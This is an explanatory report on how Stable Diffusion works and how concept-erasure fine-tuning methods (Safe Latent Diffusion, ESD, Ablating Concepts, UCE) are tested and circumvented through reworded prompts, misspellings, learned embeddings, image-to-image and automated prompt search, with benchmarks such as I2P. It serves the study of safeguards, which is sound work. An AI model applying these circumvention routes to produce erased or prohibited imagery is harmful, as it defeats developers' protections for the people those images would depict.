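# Steering image models past their intended behaviour: prompts, textual inversion and image-to-image

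## How a diffusion model turns words into a picture

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps until a picture remains. Users normally steer it with a prompt, a short description in ordinary language. With textual inversion, they can also use a learned word vector, a list of numbers that works in a prompt like a new word. With image-to-image, they supply a starting picture, which the model reworks instead of beginning from pure noise. None of these methods changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

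Developers often want to stop a model from producing certain images. One way is safety fine-tuning, which further trains a finished model or edits its weights. When the target is a single named thing, such as an airplane or a painter's style, researchers call this concept erasure. Prompts, learned word vectors and starting pictures can each bring out images that the developer tried to prevent, largely because of where each one enters the model.

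Stable Diffusion is the usual example because anyone can download it. CompVis, a research group at LMU Munich, developed it with the companies Runway and Stability AI, and it was released in August 2022. The account below describes version 1. Stable Diffusion 3 replaced that version's central network with a different design in 2024, but much of the research on concept erasure still uses version 1, and the main ideas broadly carry over to later models.

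### The compressed picture

Early diffusion models worked directly on pixels, which took a lot of time and computing power. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) ran diffusion on compressed pictures instead. They first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses a picture and a decoder rebuilds it. The compressed array of numbers is called the latent, and the diffusion model works only on latents.

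In Stable Diffusion, the encoder shrinks each side of the picture by a factor of 8. A picture of 512 × 512 pixels with three colour values each holds 786,432 numbers. Its latent has 64 × 64 positions with four values each, so it holds 16,384 numbers, 48 times fewer. The compression loses some fine detail, but when Rombach and colleagues trained models on the same hardware for the same number of steps, the one that used a factor of 8 scored 38 points better on FID than the one that worked on pixels. FID compares generated pictures with real ones, and lower scores are better. Much stronger compression lost too much information and limited the quality of the result.

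### Learning to predict noise

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the training recipe on which latent diffusion builds. Take a training picture (here, its latent z_0), draw some random noise ε, and mix the two:

z_t = √ā_t · z_0 + √(1 − ā_t) · ε

The number ā_t sets the proportions of picture and noise. It is close to 1 at the lowest noise level, where the picture is almost clean, and close to 0 at the highest, where almost none of the picture remains. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 levels. The network receives the mixture z_t and the level t, and must predict the noise that was added.

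Take a single number from a latent, z_0 = 1.0, and a level at which ā_t = 0.64, so that the two square roots are 0.8 and 0.6. If the noise happens to be −0.5, the mixture is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.5. The network receives 0.5 and ought to return −0.5. Suppose it returns −0.4: the squared error is 0.01, and training adjusts the weights slightly to make it smaller. The loss is the average of this squared error over many pictures, noise levels and draws of noise. With a prompt included, it reads:

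L = E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖² ]

Here ε_θ is the network with its weights θ, c stands for the caption in numerical form, and E means the average.

The training program added the noise itself, so it already has the right answer and nobody has to label anything. The network cannot recover the exact noise from one mixture, because many combinations of picture and noise give the same result. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the network instead learns the best average guess, which points from the noisy latent towards pictures like those in the training set. Ho and colleagues also tried a more elaborate loss, which weights the noise levels as probability theory would suggest. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, their FID was 13.51 with that loss and 3.17 with the plain version above.

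This loss does not distinguish welcome pictures from unwelcome ones. The network learns whatever the training set contains, and the developers of Stable Diffusion took theirs from LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion captioned images from the web. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card*, the public data sheet for the model, warns that LAION-5B includes adult material and is unfit for use in products without additional safety mechanisms. It also puts the computing used at 150,000 GPU-hours. Retraining on cleaner data would therefore take a lot of computing, and safety fine-tuning appeals partly because it starts from the finished model.

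### From words to embeddings

The network works with numbers, so the prompt has to be converted into them. Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A text encoder then looks up each token's vector in a fixed table and passes these vectors through a further network. This network adjusts each vector according to its neighbours, so "horn" gets a different vector after "French" than after "rhinoceros". An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word or phrase, either before or after this adjustment. Textual inversion adds a new vector to the lookup table.

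Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder of CLIP, an earlier OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions. The encoder turns every prompt into 77 embeddings of 768 numbers each; the software pads shorter prompts and cuts off longer ones. Rombach and colleagues had trained their own text encoder together with the rest of the model. CompVis instead used CLIP's pretrained encoder and kept it frozen throughout training, so the encoder retained what CLIP had already learned about words.

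Embeddings reach the denoising network, a U-Net (so called after the shape of its diagram), through layers of cross-attention. Each layer computes three sets of vectors: queries Q from the half-finished picture, one for each position, and keys K and values V from the embeddings, one of each for every token. The layer then calculates

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

where d is the length of the key vectors. QKᵀ compares every position in the picture with every token. The softmax turns the results for each position into weights that add up to 1, and the layer hands each position the average of the token values under those weights. If some position scores 2 against "dog" and 0 against "airplane", with no other tokens in play, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12, and what arrives there is mostly dog.

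These weights form a viewable map for each word. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) shows these maps for a picture of a bear and a bird, with one map for each of the two words at successive steps of the process. It also shows that changing the maps can edit the picture. More important for this report, cross-attention multiplies whatever vectors it receives. It has no test for whether a vector came from a dictionary word, or from any word at all.

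### Fifty steps from noise to picture

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and maintains software for running them, published *Stable Diffusion with 🧨 Diffusers* in 2022. Its walkthrough follows the prompt "a photograph of an astronaut riding a horse" from start to finish.

1. The text encoder turns the prompt into its 77 embeddings.
2. A random number generator fills a 64 × 64 × 4 latent with pure noise. The generator starts from a number, the seed, and with all other settings unchanged the same seed gives the same picture again.
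3. The U-Net predicts the noise in the latent, with the embeddings coming in through cross-attention.
4. A small algorithm, the scheduler, uses the prediction to compute a slightly cleaner latent.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat, about 50 times in all.
6. The decoder turns the final latent into a picture of 512 × 512 pixels.

Training used 1,000 noise levels. The scheduler can skip most of them, but skipping too many causes errors in the picture. When Hugging Face ran the same seed with 15 steps instead of 50, the composition stayed the same, but the astronaut's suit and the horse's body came out wrong.

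### Classifier-free guidance

On its own, this process follows the prompt rather loosely. An earlier remedy was to train a separate image classifier and use it to push the picture towards the desired label during generation. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) showed that the diffusion model can do this without a classifier. Ho and Salimans removed the label at random from some of the training examples, so that one network learned to predict noise both with and without a description. CompVis did the same with 10% of the captions in the later rounds of training.

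At every step the software then asks for two predictions, e_c with the prompt and e_u without it (in practice, with an empty prompt), and combines them:

guided prediction = e_u + w(e_c − e_u)

The guidance scale, w, multiplies e_c − e_u, the difference that the prompt makes to the prediction. Suppose that for one number in the latent, e_u = 0.2 and e_c = 0.3. With w = 0 the result is 0.2, and the prompt has no effect. With w = 1 it is 0.3, the prediction with the prompt. With w = 7.5, the usual setting for Stable Diffusion, it is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95, far above both predictions. Ho and Salimans write the same formula as (1 + w)e_c − w·e_u, so 7.5 here is 6.5 in their paper. Each step needs both predictions, so a run of 50 steps takes 100.

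Exaggeration on this scale improves the pictures considerably. When Rombach and colleagues tested their text-to-image model on captions from MS-COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, a scale of only 1.5 improved the FID from 23.31 to 12.63. Stronger guidance also makes the pictures less varied. Ho and Salimans illustrate this with three overlapping clouds of points, one for each class. As guidance grows stronger, each cloud moves away from the other two and shrinks. Hugging Face warns that a very high scale gives less diverse images, and suggests values between 7 and 8.5.

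Guidance matters for concept erasure because it multiplies the difference between the model's prediction for the prompt and its prediction for an empty prompt. If fine-tuning has made these predictions identical for "airplane", the word has no effect. If a difference of 0.01 remains, a guidance scale of 7.5 increases it to 0.075 at each of the 50 steps.

### What the user can reach

A user can therefore influence the picture at three points without changing any weights: the text of the prompt, the word vectors that represent it, and the latent from which denoising starts. How many of these the user can change depends on where the model runs.

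Users of a hosted model send requests to the operator's servers, where the weights stay, while users of an open-weight model download the weights and run them without the developer's oversight. Stable Diffusion was available both ways from the beginning. Willison (2022), writing a week after the release in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, mentions a website that generated pictures from typed prompts, but he saw the crucial difference from OpenAI's DALL-E as the developers' release of the whole model for people to run at home. In the current version of the software, documented in Hugging Face's *Text-to-image*, the function that generates a picture has ordinary options for supplying a prompt, ready-made embeddings in place of a prompt, and a starting latent.

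| Input | Typical hosted service | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Word vectors | No; the operator's encoder computes them from the text | Yes |
| Starting latent | Indirectly at most, through a seed or an uploaded picture | Yes |

Some hosted services offer more than the table shows, but all of them can check the prompt before generation and the picture afterwards, and can close the account of someone who keeps trying to get around these checks. Stable Diffusion also came with a content filter that returns a black image when it detects sexual or otherwise unsuitable content. But on a downloaded copy, the filter runs on the user's own computer, where the developer can't control it.

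Researchers who test safety-tuned models make a related distinction between white-box and black-box testing. In white-box testing, they have the model's weights and can calculate exactly how a small change to any input would change the prediction. In black-box testing, they don't have the weights and can only try inputs and look at the results. A tester who has the original Stable Diffusion but not the safety-tuned copy is still doing black-box testing, though much better equipped than someone with no weights at all. Developers of an open-weight model have to assume white-box access, since everyone who downloads the model has it.

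### Three senses of "unintended"

People call an image "unintended" for quite different reasons.

Some outputs are unforeseen defects, which a user can run into without breaking any rule. CompVis took no extra steps to remove duplicate pictures from the training data, and later observed that the model had memorised some of them. The model also fails at simple arrangements such as a red cube on top of a blue sphere.

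Other outputs violate the developer's policy. CompVis's list of misuses includes impersonating people without their consent, representing people in demeaning ways, and depicting extreme violence. Rombach and colleagues anticipated such misuse in 2021, when they wrote that cheaper image generation would make manipulated pictures easier to produce and that "deep fakes" harm women disproportionately.

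Legislatures and courts decide which outputs are illegal, and the law differs between countries. Many countries make it a crime to produce or possess sexual images of children, in some cases including wholly synthetic ones, and a developer's terms cannot permit what the law forbids. Many other images are legal but still break a developer's policy. The Stable Diffusion licence distinguishes between the two and, as Hugging Face summarises it, bars users from deliberately producing or sharing "illegal or harmful" content.

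Experiments on concept erasure mostly concern a narrow form of unintended behaviour in the policy sense. A researcher trains a model to stop drawing French horns, then finds a way to make it draw one. The picture is legal and harmless, and it is unintended only because someone tried to remove the concept. This makes French horns a convenient stand-in for content that no one should generate just for a test.

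The techniques use the same arithmetic whether a tester is recovering an erased French horn or an artist is making a picture. CompVis names artworks and design among the uses for which it released the model, and artists rely on all three inputs every day. An illustrator might reword a prompt until the light is right, teach the model a word for her own dog so that the dog looks the same on every page of a picture book, or supply a pencil sketch and ask for a watercolour.

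## How safety fine-tuning suppresses a concept

Within about a year of Stable Diffusion's release, researchers had published several ways to stop it from drawing a named concept. Safe Latent Diffusion (November 2022) leaves the weights alone and changes the sampling calculation, as the simpler negative prompt does. Erased Stable Diffusion and Ablating Concepts (both March 2023) train the finished model further. Unified Concept Editing (August 2023) computes new values for some of the weights without training.

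We can compare them using one number from a latent again. The original model predicts 0.2 for it with an empty prompt and 0.3 with "airplane", so a guidance scale of 7.5 gives 0.95.

### Steering away during sampling

A negative prompt is a second piece of text that describes what the user doesn't want to see. Guidance then starts from e_s, the prediction for the unwanted concept, instead of the empty-prompt prediction e_u, and moves towards e_p, the prediction for the user's prompt:

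guided prediction = e_s + w(e_p − e_s)

Suppose the user asks for "a busy airport", for which the model predicts 0.28. Ordinary guidance gives 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.08 = 0.8, and the picture will probably contain airplanes. With "airplane" as the negative prompt, the result is 0.3 + 7.5 × (−0.02) = 0.15. The software still makes two predictions per step, so the negative prompt requires no extra computation.

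Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, objected that negative prompts always change the picture a great deal, and that users need them for other purposes. For a more selective correction, they kept all three predictions and subtracted a safety term γ:

guided prediction = e_u + w(e_p − e_u − γ), where γ = μ(e_s − e_u)

The software computes μ separately for each number in the latent. Where the prompt's prediction exceeds the concept's by more than a small threshold, μ is 0 and nothing changes. Elsewhere, μ is the distance between the two predictions multiplied by a large constant, up to a maximum of 1. In the airport example, the distance is 0.02 and the constant is 1,000 (the medium setting). Their product is 20, so μ is limited to 1. γ is then 0.1, and the result is 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.08 − 0.1) = 0.05. In all but the strongest setting, the correction begins after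 several steps, when the composition has taken shape.

To test Safe Latent Diffusion, Schramowski and colleagues collected 4,703 prompts that real users had written and that tended to produce violent, sexual, hateful or otherwise inappropriate pictures. Two image classifiers flagged 39% of the original model's pictures, 18% of those made with a negative prompt and 9% of those made with the method's strongest setting. The classifiers' false-positive rate was also about 9%, so few of the pictures flagged at that setting may have actually been inappropriate. An automatic scorer found toxic language in only 1.5% of the prompts, so a list of forbidden words would have caught very few of them.

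The third prediction increases the computation in each step by about half. The strongest setting also worsened the FID from 14.43 to 18.76, although about 64% of users in a comparison rated its images at least as good as the originals.

Safe Latent Diffusion steers an image away from the model's own prediction of the unwanted concept, so the model must have learned something about that concept. Schramowski and colleagues therefore advised against removing all such material from the training data. The concept remains in the weights, and a user who runs the model locally can skip the correction by using the ordinary sampling program.

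### Training the model against its own prediction

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, moved negative guidance from the sampling program into the weights. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs no pictures, only the name of the concept. It starts from a description of the model they would like to have:

P_new(x) ∝ P(x) / P(c|x)^η

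P(x) is the probability that the original model generates picture x, and P(c|x) is the probability that x counts as an example of concept c. The exponent η sets the strength of the suppression. With η = 1, a picture that is 90% likely to count as an airplane has its probability divided by 0.9, while one that is 1% likely has its probability divided by 0.01, so the second picture becomes 90 times more probable relative to the first.

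Bayes' rule replaces P(c|x) with P(x|c)P(c)/P(x). The next step is to take logarithms and then the gradient, which is the direction in which a picture would have to change to become more probable. P(c) doesn't depend on the picture, so it drops out:

∇log P_new(x) = ∇log P(x) − η(∇log P(x|c) − ∇log P(x))

A diffusion model already estimates these gradients. At any given noise level, its noise prediction is the gradient multiplied by a fixed negative number. Putting the noise predictions in place of the gradients gives the target for training:

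target = e_u − η(e_c − e_u)

This is the formula for classifier-free guidance with −η in place of the guidance scale. Training then goes as follows:

1. The program makes two copies of the model and freezes one of them.
2. The other copy, the one to be edited, starts denoising a latent with the prompt "airplane" and stops partway.
3. The frozen copy predicts the noise in that latent twice, once with "airplane" and once with an empty prompt, and the program combines the two predictions into the target.
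4. The edited copy makes its own prediction for "airplane", and the program adjusts its weights to reduce the squared difference from the target.

Gandikota and colleagues repeated this 1,000 times for each concept, using one latent each time. That takes very little computation compared with training a model from scratch.

In the airplane example, the target with η = 1 is 0.2 − (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.1. If training reaches the target and the prediction for an empty prompt stays at 0.2, guidance at 7.5 gives 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.1 − 0.2) = −0.55, compared with 0.95 in the original model. Guidance now pushes the picture away from airplanes as strongly as it pushed towards them before.

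Aiming below 0.2 also leaves a margin for error. If training only lowers the value to 0.11, guidance still gives −0.475. A method that aimed for exactly 0.2 and ended at 0.21 would give 0.275, which still leans slightly towards an airplane.

The effect also depends on which weights fine-tuning changes. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, which feed the prompt into the model. ESD-u changes all the other layers of the U-Net, which help draw a car whether or not the prompt contains the word "car". When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style, ESD-x removed it mainly where the prompt named him, while ESD-u also removed parts of it from other painters' pictures. They recommend ESD-x for artists' styles and ESD-u for objects and for nudity, which often appears when the prompt doesn't mention it.

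Both versions of ESD removed much of what they targeted. In a small study, 13 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely a picture was to be by a particular artist. Imitations from the original model averaged 3.21. After ESD-x erased the artist, the average was 1.12, compared with 2.00 for Safe Latent Diffusion and 2.22 for negative prompts. On Schramowski's 4,703 prompts, a detector found exposed body parts in 796 pictures from the original model and in 134 after ESD-u, a reduction of 83%.

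Stronger erasure also does more damage to other concepts. Raising η from 1 to 10 increased that reduction from 83% to 92%, but the drop in accuracy on pictures of ten ordinary objects grew from 7% to 34%. This is partly because the target specifies what to move away from but not what to draw instead. *All but One* (2023) reports that ESD tends to turn the erased concept into something unrelated and to disturb the layout of other pictures. *CRCE* (2025) reports that the loss function ignores related concepts that should also disappear and unrelated ones that should stay.

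A user can't leave ESD out, because there is no separate step to skip. Gandikota and colleagues also claimed that nobody could circumvent it even with access to the weights, so developers could distribute the weights safely. Their experiments don't establish this, because they tested the edited models with ordinary prompts and not with learned word vectors, starting pictures or further training. Releasing an edited model also doesn't withdraw an original that is already public, so this kind of erasure is most useful before a model's first release.

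### Overwriting a concept with a substitute

In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) first trained the model to do badly on pictures of the concept they wanted to remove. This gradually made the model produce noise and damaged similar concepts. They then trained it to draw a substitute instead. The developer chooses this substitute, called the anchor concept, which is usually a broader category. To remove Grumpy Cat, a cat famous on the internet, they used "cat" as the anchor.

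They had ChatGPT write 200 prompts about cats and generated 1,000 pictures from them. They then made a second version of each prompt with "Grumpy Cat" in place of "cat". For each picture, the program adds noise and compares the model's predictions for the two prompts. With c for the target prompt and a for the anchor prompt, and leaving out a weight for the noise level, the loss is

L = E[ ‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − sg(ε_θ(z_t, t, a))‖² ]

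Here sg stands for "stop-gradient". The program treats the anchor prediction as a fixed answer and changes the weights only to bring the target prediction closer to it. Kumari and colleagues took both predictions from the model being trained, which avoids keeping a second copy in memory. Because "cat" is part of "Grumpy Cat", they also added ordinary training on the cat pictures to keep the model's output for "cat" from drifting.

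If the anchor for "airplane" were "vehicle", and the model predicted 0.24 for it, the prediction for "airplane" would move from 0.3 to 0.24. Guidance would then give 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.5, the same as for "vehicle". The user should get a normal picture of some vehicle, without ESD's push towards an unknown result. The anchor has to be safe, though. When Kumari and colleagues tried to remove pictures that the model had memorised, the reworded captions they used as anchors often reproduced the same pictures, so they had to filter those pictures out of the training set first. The share of near-copies then fell from 60.1% to 0.3% on average over eight cases.

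"Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models" tests removing a concept, such as Grumpy Cat, by fine-tuning the cross-attention layers, the whole U-Net, or only the word embeddings. Changing only the embeddings worked well when the name was spelled correctly, but a small misspelling could bring Grumpy Cat back. Changing the cross-attention layers worked better against misspellings, presumably because misspelled names pass through those layers too.

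The method takes about five minutes per concept. It did little damage to unrelated pictures, with an average FID of 16.99 compared with 16.35 for the original model. The damage to similar concepts was greater. For example, removing Van Gogh somewhat degraded pictures in the style of Monet. As with ESD, the change is in the weights, so a user can't simply switch it off. However, Kumari and colleagues were more cautious about what this achieves, acknowledging that someone with the weights could reintroduce the concept and that someone without them might still find a prompt that produces it.

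### Solving for new weights

ESD and Ablating Concepts approach their targets through many small adjustments. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, instead calculated the new weights in one go. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) changes only the matrices that turn an embedding into the keys and values of cross-attention. For each matrix W it looks for the new values that minimise

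Σ ‖W c_i − v_i‖² + Σ ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖²

The first sum covers the embeddings c_i of the concepts to erase. Each v_i is the output that the old matrix gave for a substitute, such as "art" in place of an artist's name. The second sum covers the embeddings c_j of concepts to preserve, whose outputs should stay as they were. This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a straight line to points, and it has an exact solution:

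W = (Σ v_i c_iᵀ + Σ W_old c_j c_jᵀ)(Σ c_i c_iᵀ + Σ c_j c_jᵀ)⁻¹

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, (1, 0) for "airplane" and (0, 1) for "dog", and the matrix has the single row (3, 1). It gives 3 for "airplane" and 1 for "dog", and the edit should lower "airplane" to 2 while keeping "dog" at 1. The first bracket is 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (2, 1), and the second is the identity matrix, so the new row is (2, 1). "Glider", at (0.8, 0.2), falls from 2.6 to 1.8 even though it is in neither list. This side effect is welcome for gliders, but the edit can also cause unwanted changes to a nearby concept that the developer forgot to preserve.

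The calculation takes less than a minute. The table below covers ten objects, erased one at a time with ESD-u and with UCE. For each method and for the original model, it gives the percentage of pictures in which the same kind of classifier recognised the object named in the prompt.

| Erased object | Erased object: original | ESD-u | UCE | Other nine objects: original | ESD-u | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
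| French horn | 99.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 75.8 | 49.4 | 77.0 |
| Parachute | 98.0 | 23.8 | 1.4 | 76.0 | 65.4 | 77.4 |
| Garbage truck | 85.4 | 10.4 | 14.8 | 77.4 | 51.5 | 78.7 |
| Church | 73.8 | 54.2 | 8.4 | 78.7 | 71.6 | 80.2 |
| Average of all ten | 78.2 | 12.6 | 2.6 | 78.2 | 63.2 | 79.8 |

ESD-u had trouble with churches because it tended to remove the crosses and leave the buildings. UCE did better on nearly every object and barely affected the other objects, even though Gandikota and colleagues gave it no list of concepts to preserve in this test. But the prompts used the exact name of the erased object, which is the input UCE solves its equation for.

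UCE does less well with concepts that appear without being named. On Schramowski's prompts, it reduced the number of pictures with nudity by 49%, compared with 64% for ESD-u. The ESD paper gives 83% for its own method, so the details of the count matter. UCE can also erase only so many concepts before image quality falls. Erasing 100 artists raised the FID from 14.49 to 15.09, but erasing 500 raised it to 72.40, even with other artists on the list to preserve. As with the two training methods, a user can't switch UCE off, because the edited matrices are part of the model.

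### Their place in current research

All of these methods except the plain negative prompt still serve as baselines in 2026. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks twelve techniques, including ESD, Ablating Concepts, UCE and Safe Latent Diffusion, almost entirely on Stable Diffusion 1.4. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026), which studies what happens when a developer removes one concept after another, also uses ESD-x and Ablating Concepts as baselines.

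*Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) describes the original ESD recipe as incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3, which uses flow matching. In flow matching, the network predicts a velocity (the direction from noise to picture), whereas older models predict the noise. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version of the ESD loss that works on velocities, and *FlowErase-RL* (2026) uses ESD as a baseline for flow-matching models.

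UCE has been easier to apply to other models because it needs only linear layers that take the text as input. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) keeps it as a baseline for this reason, and *Empty SPACE* (2026) builds on its equation to produce matrices with many zero entries. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) lists two larger-scale descendants of UCE, one that removes up to 100 concepts and another that makes more than 1,000 edits at once.

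### What the loss leaves open

ESD computes its loss for the embedding of the text the developer chose, such as "airplane". The original model might also predict 0.3 for a different embedding, but training never compares that prediction with a target. If the prediction is still 0.3 after training, guidance gives 0.95 as before, and the model generates an airplane again.

Fine-tuning may therefore block the inputs that the developer chose and some similar ones, while leaving other ways of reaching the concept at least partly open. This doesn't follow from the formula alone, because all embeddings pass through the same weights. An adjustment made for "airplane" also changes the predictions for other inputs, perhaps by enough to suppress those too. Experiments are needed to determine how far the effect spreads.

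Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-x to erase five descriptions of the Eiffel Tower that did not use its usual name, such as "a famous landmark of Paris". When asked for the tower by name, the original model drew it in 79 of 100 pictures, and the edited models drew it in 38 on average. Gandikota and colleagues concluded that ESD responds to the meaning of a phrase as well as to its words. That is a fair reading of the drop, but the edited models still drew the tower almost half as often as the original. Kumari and colleagues found a similar gap after removing Van Gogh, because the model could still produce one of his best-known paintings from its title. They fixed this by removing the painting separately, which works only for gaps that someone has found.

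UCE's equation allows the same thing, as the example above shows. After the edit, the matrix gives 2 for "airplane", but it gives 3, the old value for "airplane", for the embedding (1, 1). A real matrix has hundreds of rows and a model has several such layers, so there may be no single embedding that restores all the old values, but the equation doesn't rule one out.

Another gap is that neither ESD nor Ablating Concepts has to train on latents made from photographs of the target, which a user would supply with image-to-image. ESD trains on latents that the edited model produces for "airplane", and these should look less like airplanes as training succeeds. Ablating Concepts normally uses noisy pictures of the anchor. The choice of latents can affect what is removed. When Kumari and colleagues tried training on pictures of the target instead, the model lost some famous paintings that the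 standard version had missed, but the method did slightly worse on specific characters and animals.

A negative prompt compares predictions at every step, whatever text or vector produced them. If an unfamiliar embedding leads to a prediction of 0.3 and the negative prompt "airplane" also gives 0.3, the result is 0.3 + 7.5 × 0 = 0.3, far below 0.95. But someone who holds the weights can leave the negative prompt out. ESD, Ablating Concepts and UCE prevent this by building the suppression into the weights, but they target a list of inputs chosen in advance. Some later methods extend the list by searching for inputs that still produce the concept and training against those as well.

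## Steering with the wording of a prompt

Any user can change the text of a prompt, whether the model is hosted or downloaded. Most people learn by trial and error which words produce which pictures, a practice called prompt engineering. Their findings also help explain why users can often still generate a concept after it has been removed by name.

### How wording changes a picture

Adding "watercolour" to the prompt "a dog on a beach" keeps the dog and the beach but makes the whole picture look painted. In cross-attention, "dog" gets high weights mainly at the positions where the dog will appear, while a style term can get some weight almost everywhere. Word order also matters, because CLIP's text encoder works from left to right and each word affects only the embeddings of the words after it. Moving "watercolour" from the end of the prompt to the beginning therefore changes the embeddings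 of "dog" and "beach", and often the picture.

Many programs for running Stable Diffusion also let the user emphasize a single word, whereas the guidance scale strengthens the whole prompt. The simplest method multiplies that word's embedding by a number before cross-attention. In the earlier example, a position scored 2 against "dog" and 0 against "airplane", which gave attention weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Multiplying the embedding of "dog" by 1.5 raises its score to 3 and its weight to 0.95. The values that "dog" contributes also grow by half, so the amount of "dog" that reaches the position rises from 0.88 to 1.43.

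A prompt can also combine things that seldom appear together in the training pictures, such as an astronaut and a horse. Researchers call a model's ability to draw such combinations compositionality, and Mansi and colleagues cite it as a reason retraining on cleaner data is often ineffective. A model trained without pictures of airplanes might still be able to draw wings, rows of small round windows and a runway, and a prompt could ask for all of them together.

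Stable Diffusion 2's developers filtered sexual images out of its training data. Yet when Schramowski and colleagues ran their prompts for sexual content on it, 29% of the pictures were still flagged, compared with 35% for an earlier version. The model may have produced sexual images by combining other concepts it had learned. The filter may also have missed some pictures, and the classifiers sometimes flag harmless ones.

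### Many routes to the same dog

A user who wants an image of a dog can ask for "a dog" or "a spaniel". Describing "a furry pet that barks and fetches sticks" should also work, and so might a scene that implies a dog, such as a shepherd moving his flock across a hill. These prompts have few words in common and give cross-attention different embeddings, but the model's predictions for all of them can lead to a dog. The Eiffel Tower and misspelled Grumpy Cat examples in the previous section also show this. Users can also write prompts in other languages, and *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee et al., 2024) includes multilingual prompts in its tests of erased models.

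Even a single phrase covers more than one point in the space of embeddings. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Concept is More Than a Word*, added random noise to the embedding of a prompt for a photo of a church and ran the resulting pictures through a classifier. Without noise, "church" was among the classifier's top five guesses for every picture. This fell to 91% of pictures at a noise ratio of 0.3, 54% at 0.5 and 4% at 0.8. They used the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the result shows how large a region of embeddings the developer has to cover, but not how much of that region any particular edit misses.

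### Accidents, rewording and automated search

People use "prompt attack" for three quite different situations, and a test of one of them says little about the others.

Sometimes a user gets an unwanted picture from an ordinary prompt, without trying to. Schramowski and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion short, neutral prompts that differed only in the country they named, and generated 100 pictures for each of 50 countries. On average, 35% of the pictures contained nudity, and for Japan over 75% did. The training data had a similar slant. Among the 100 training images closest to each prompt, an average of 22% contained nudity, and for Japan about 90% did.

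Someone who knows that a name no longer works can deliberately reword the prompt. This takes no software or technical knowledge, and the new prompt reads like any other. Pham and colleagues give the example "a yellow fruit that monkeys love", which will probably produce a banana.

In an automated search, which can be white-box or black-box, a program repeatedly changes and scores a text, keeping the version that scores best. The text encoder converts any sequence of tokens into embeddings, so the final text may make no sense to a reader. Testers can use such a search to find gaps that no person would think of. But its success rate doesn't predict how often ordinary users will run into the erased concept, because hardly anyone would type such text by chance.

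### I2P: a test built from users' prompts

Schramowski and colleagues collected 4,703 prompts that are now a standard test called I2P, short for "inappropriate image prompts". They chose 26 keywords and phrases for seven categories, including violence, self-harm and sexual content. For each keyword or phrase, they searched Lexica, a website that stores Stable Diffusion pictures with their prompts, and took the prompts of the top 250 results. Lexica matched the keywords against the pictures rather than the prompt text, so many of the collected prompts contain no explicit term, and they found no clear link between the most frequent words and inappropriate pictures.

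They generated ten pictures from each prompt. Overall, 39% of the original model's pictures were flagged, ranging from 34% for harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking images. The rate also varied between prompts. Someone who tried 25 of them could expect at least one to give flagged pictures almost every time.

I2P is a reasonable test of what happens when people use a model without trying to defeat a safeguard. The people who wrote the prompts were using ordinary Stable Diffusion and had no erased concept to work around. Some of them probably wanted the pictures they got, but Lexica doesn't record what they intended. The often-quoted figure that only 1.5% of the prompts are toxic needs care because it comes from Perspective, a scorer developed for online comments, and a prompt can describe something gruesome without insulting anyone.

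A low score on I2P therefore can't show that a model withstands deliberate rewording, let alone an automated search. The score also depends on how the two classifiers were built to identify inappropriate images. One was trained on moral ratings that people in the United States gave to photographs. The other detected nudity, and Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitals.

Results differ greatly between papers, even with the same prompts. The reductions already mentioned for ESD were 83% and 64%, but Pham and colleagues found only 49%, with the number of exposed body parts falling from 743 to 377. UCE did worse than ESD in its own paper but better in Pham and colleagues' tests, with a 66% reduction. Differences in the layers trained and in what counts as nudity could explain much of this variation.

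### Twelve erasure techniques under the same conditions

Mansi and colleagues built eval-unlearn, a software library released with a paper in September 2026, to reduce this confusion. It runs twelve erasure techniques through the same program and offers nine metrics:

- I2P measures how often the concept appears with users' prompts.
- Ring-A-Bell, MMA-Diffusion and P4D measure how often it appears with prompts from three kinds of automated search.
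- FID, CLIP score and TIFA measure picture quality and how well the pictures match their prompts.
- ERR and UA-IRA measure how well the model forgets one concept while keeping others.

ERR is the harmonic mean of forgetting, retention and robustness, so a single poor result lowers it a lot. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of only 0.25.

Not every I2P figure is comparable, even with the common program. According to *ASR I2P*, part of Eval-Learn's documentation, a test for nudity uses only the prompts in the sexual category, up to 500 by default, and only the nudity detector. Its result can't be compared directly with the 39% from Schramowski and colleagues, who used all seven categories and two classifiers.

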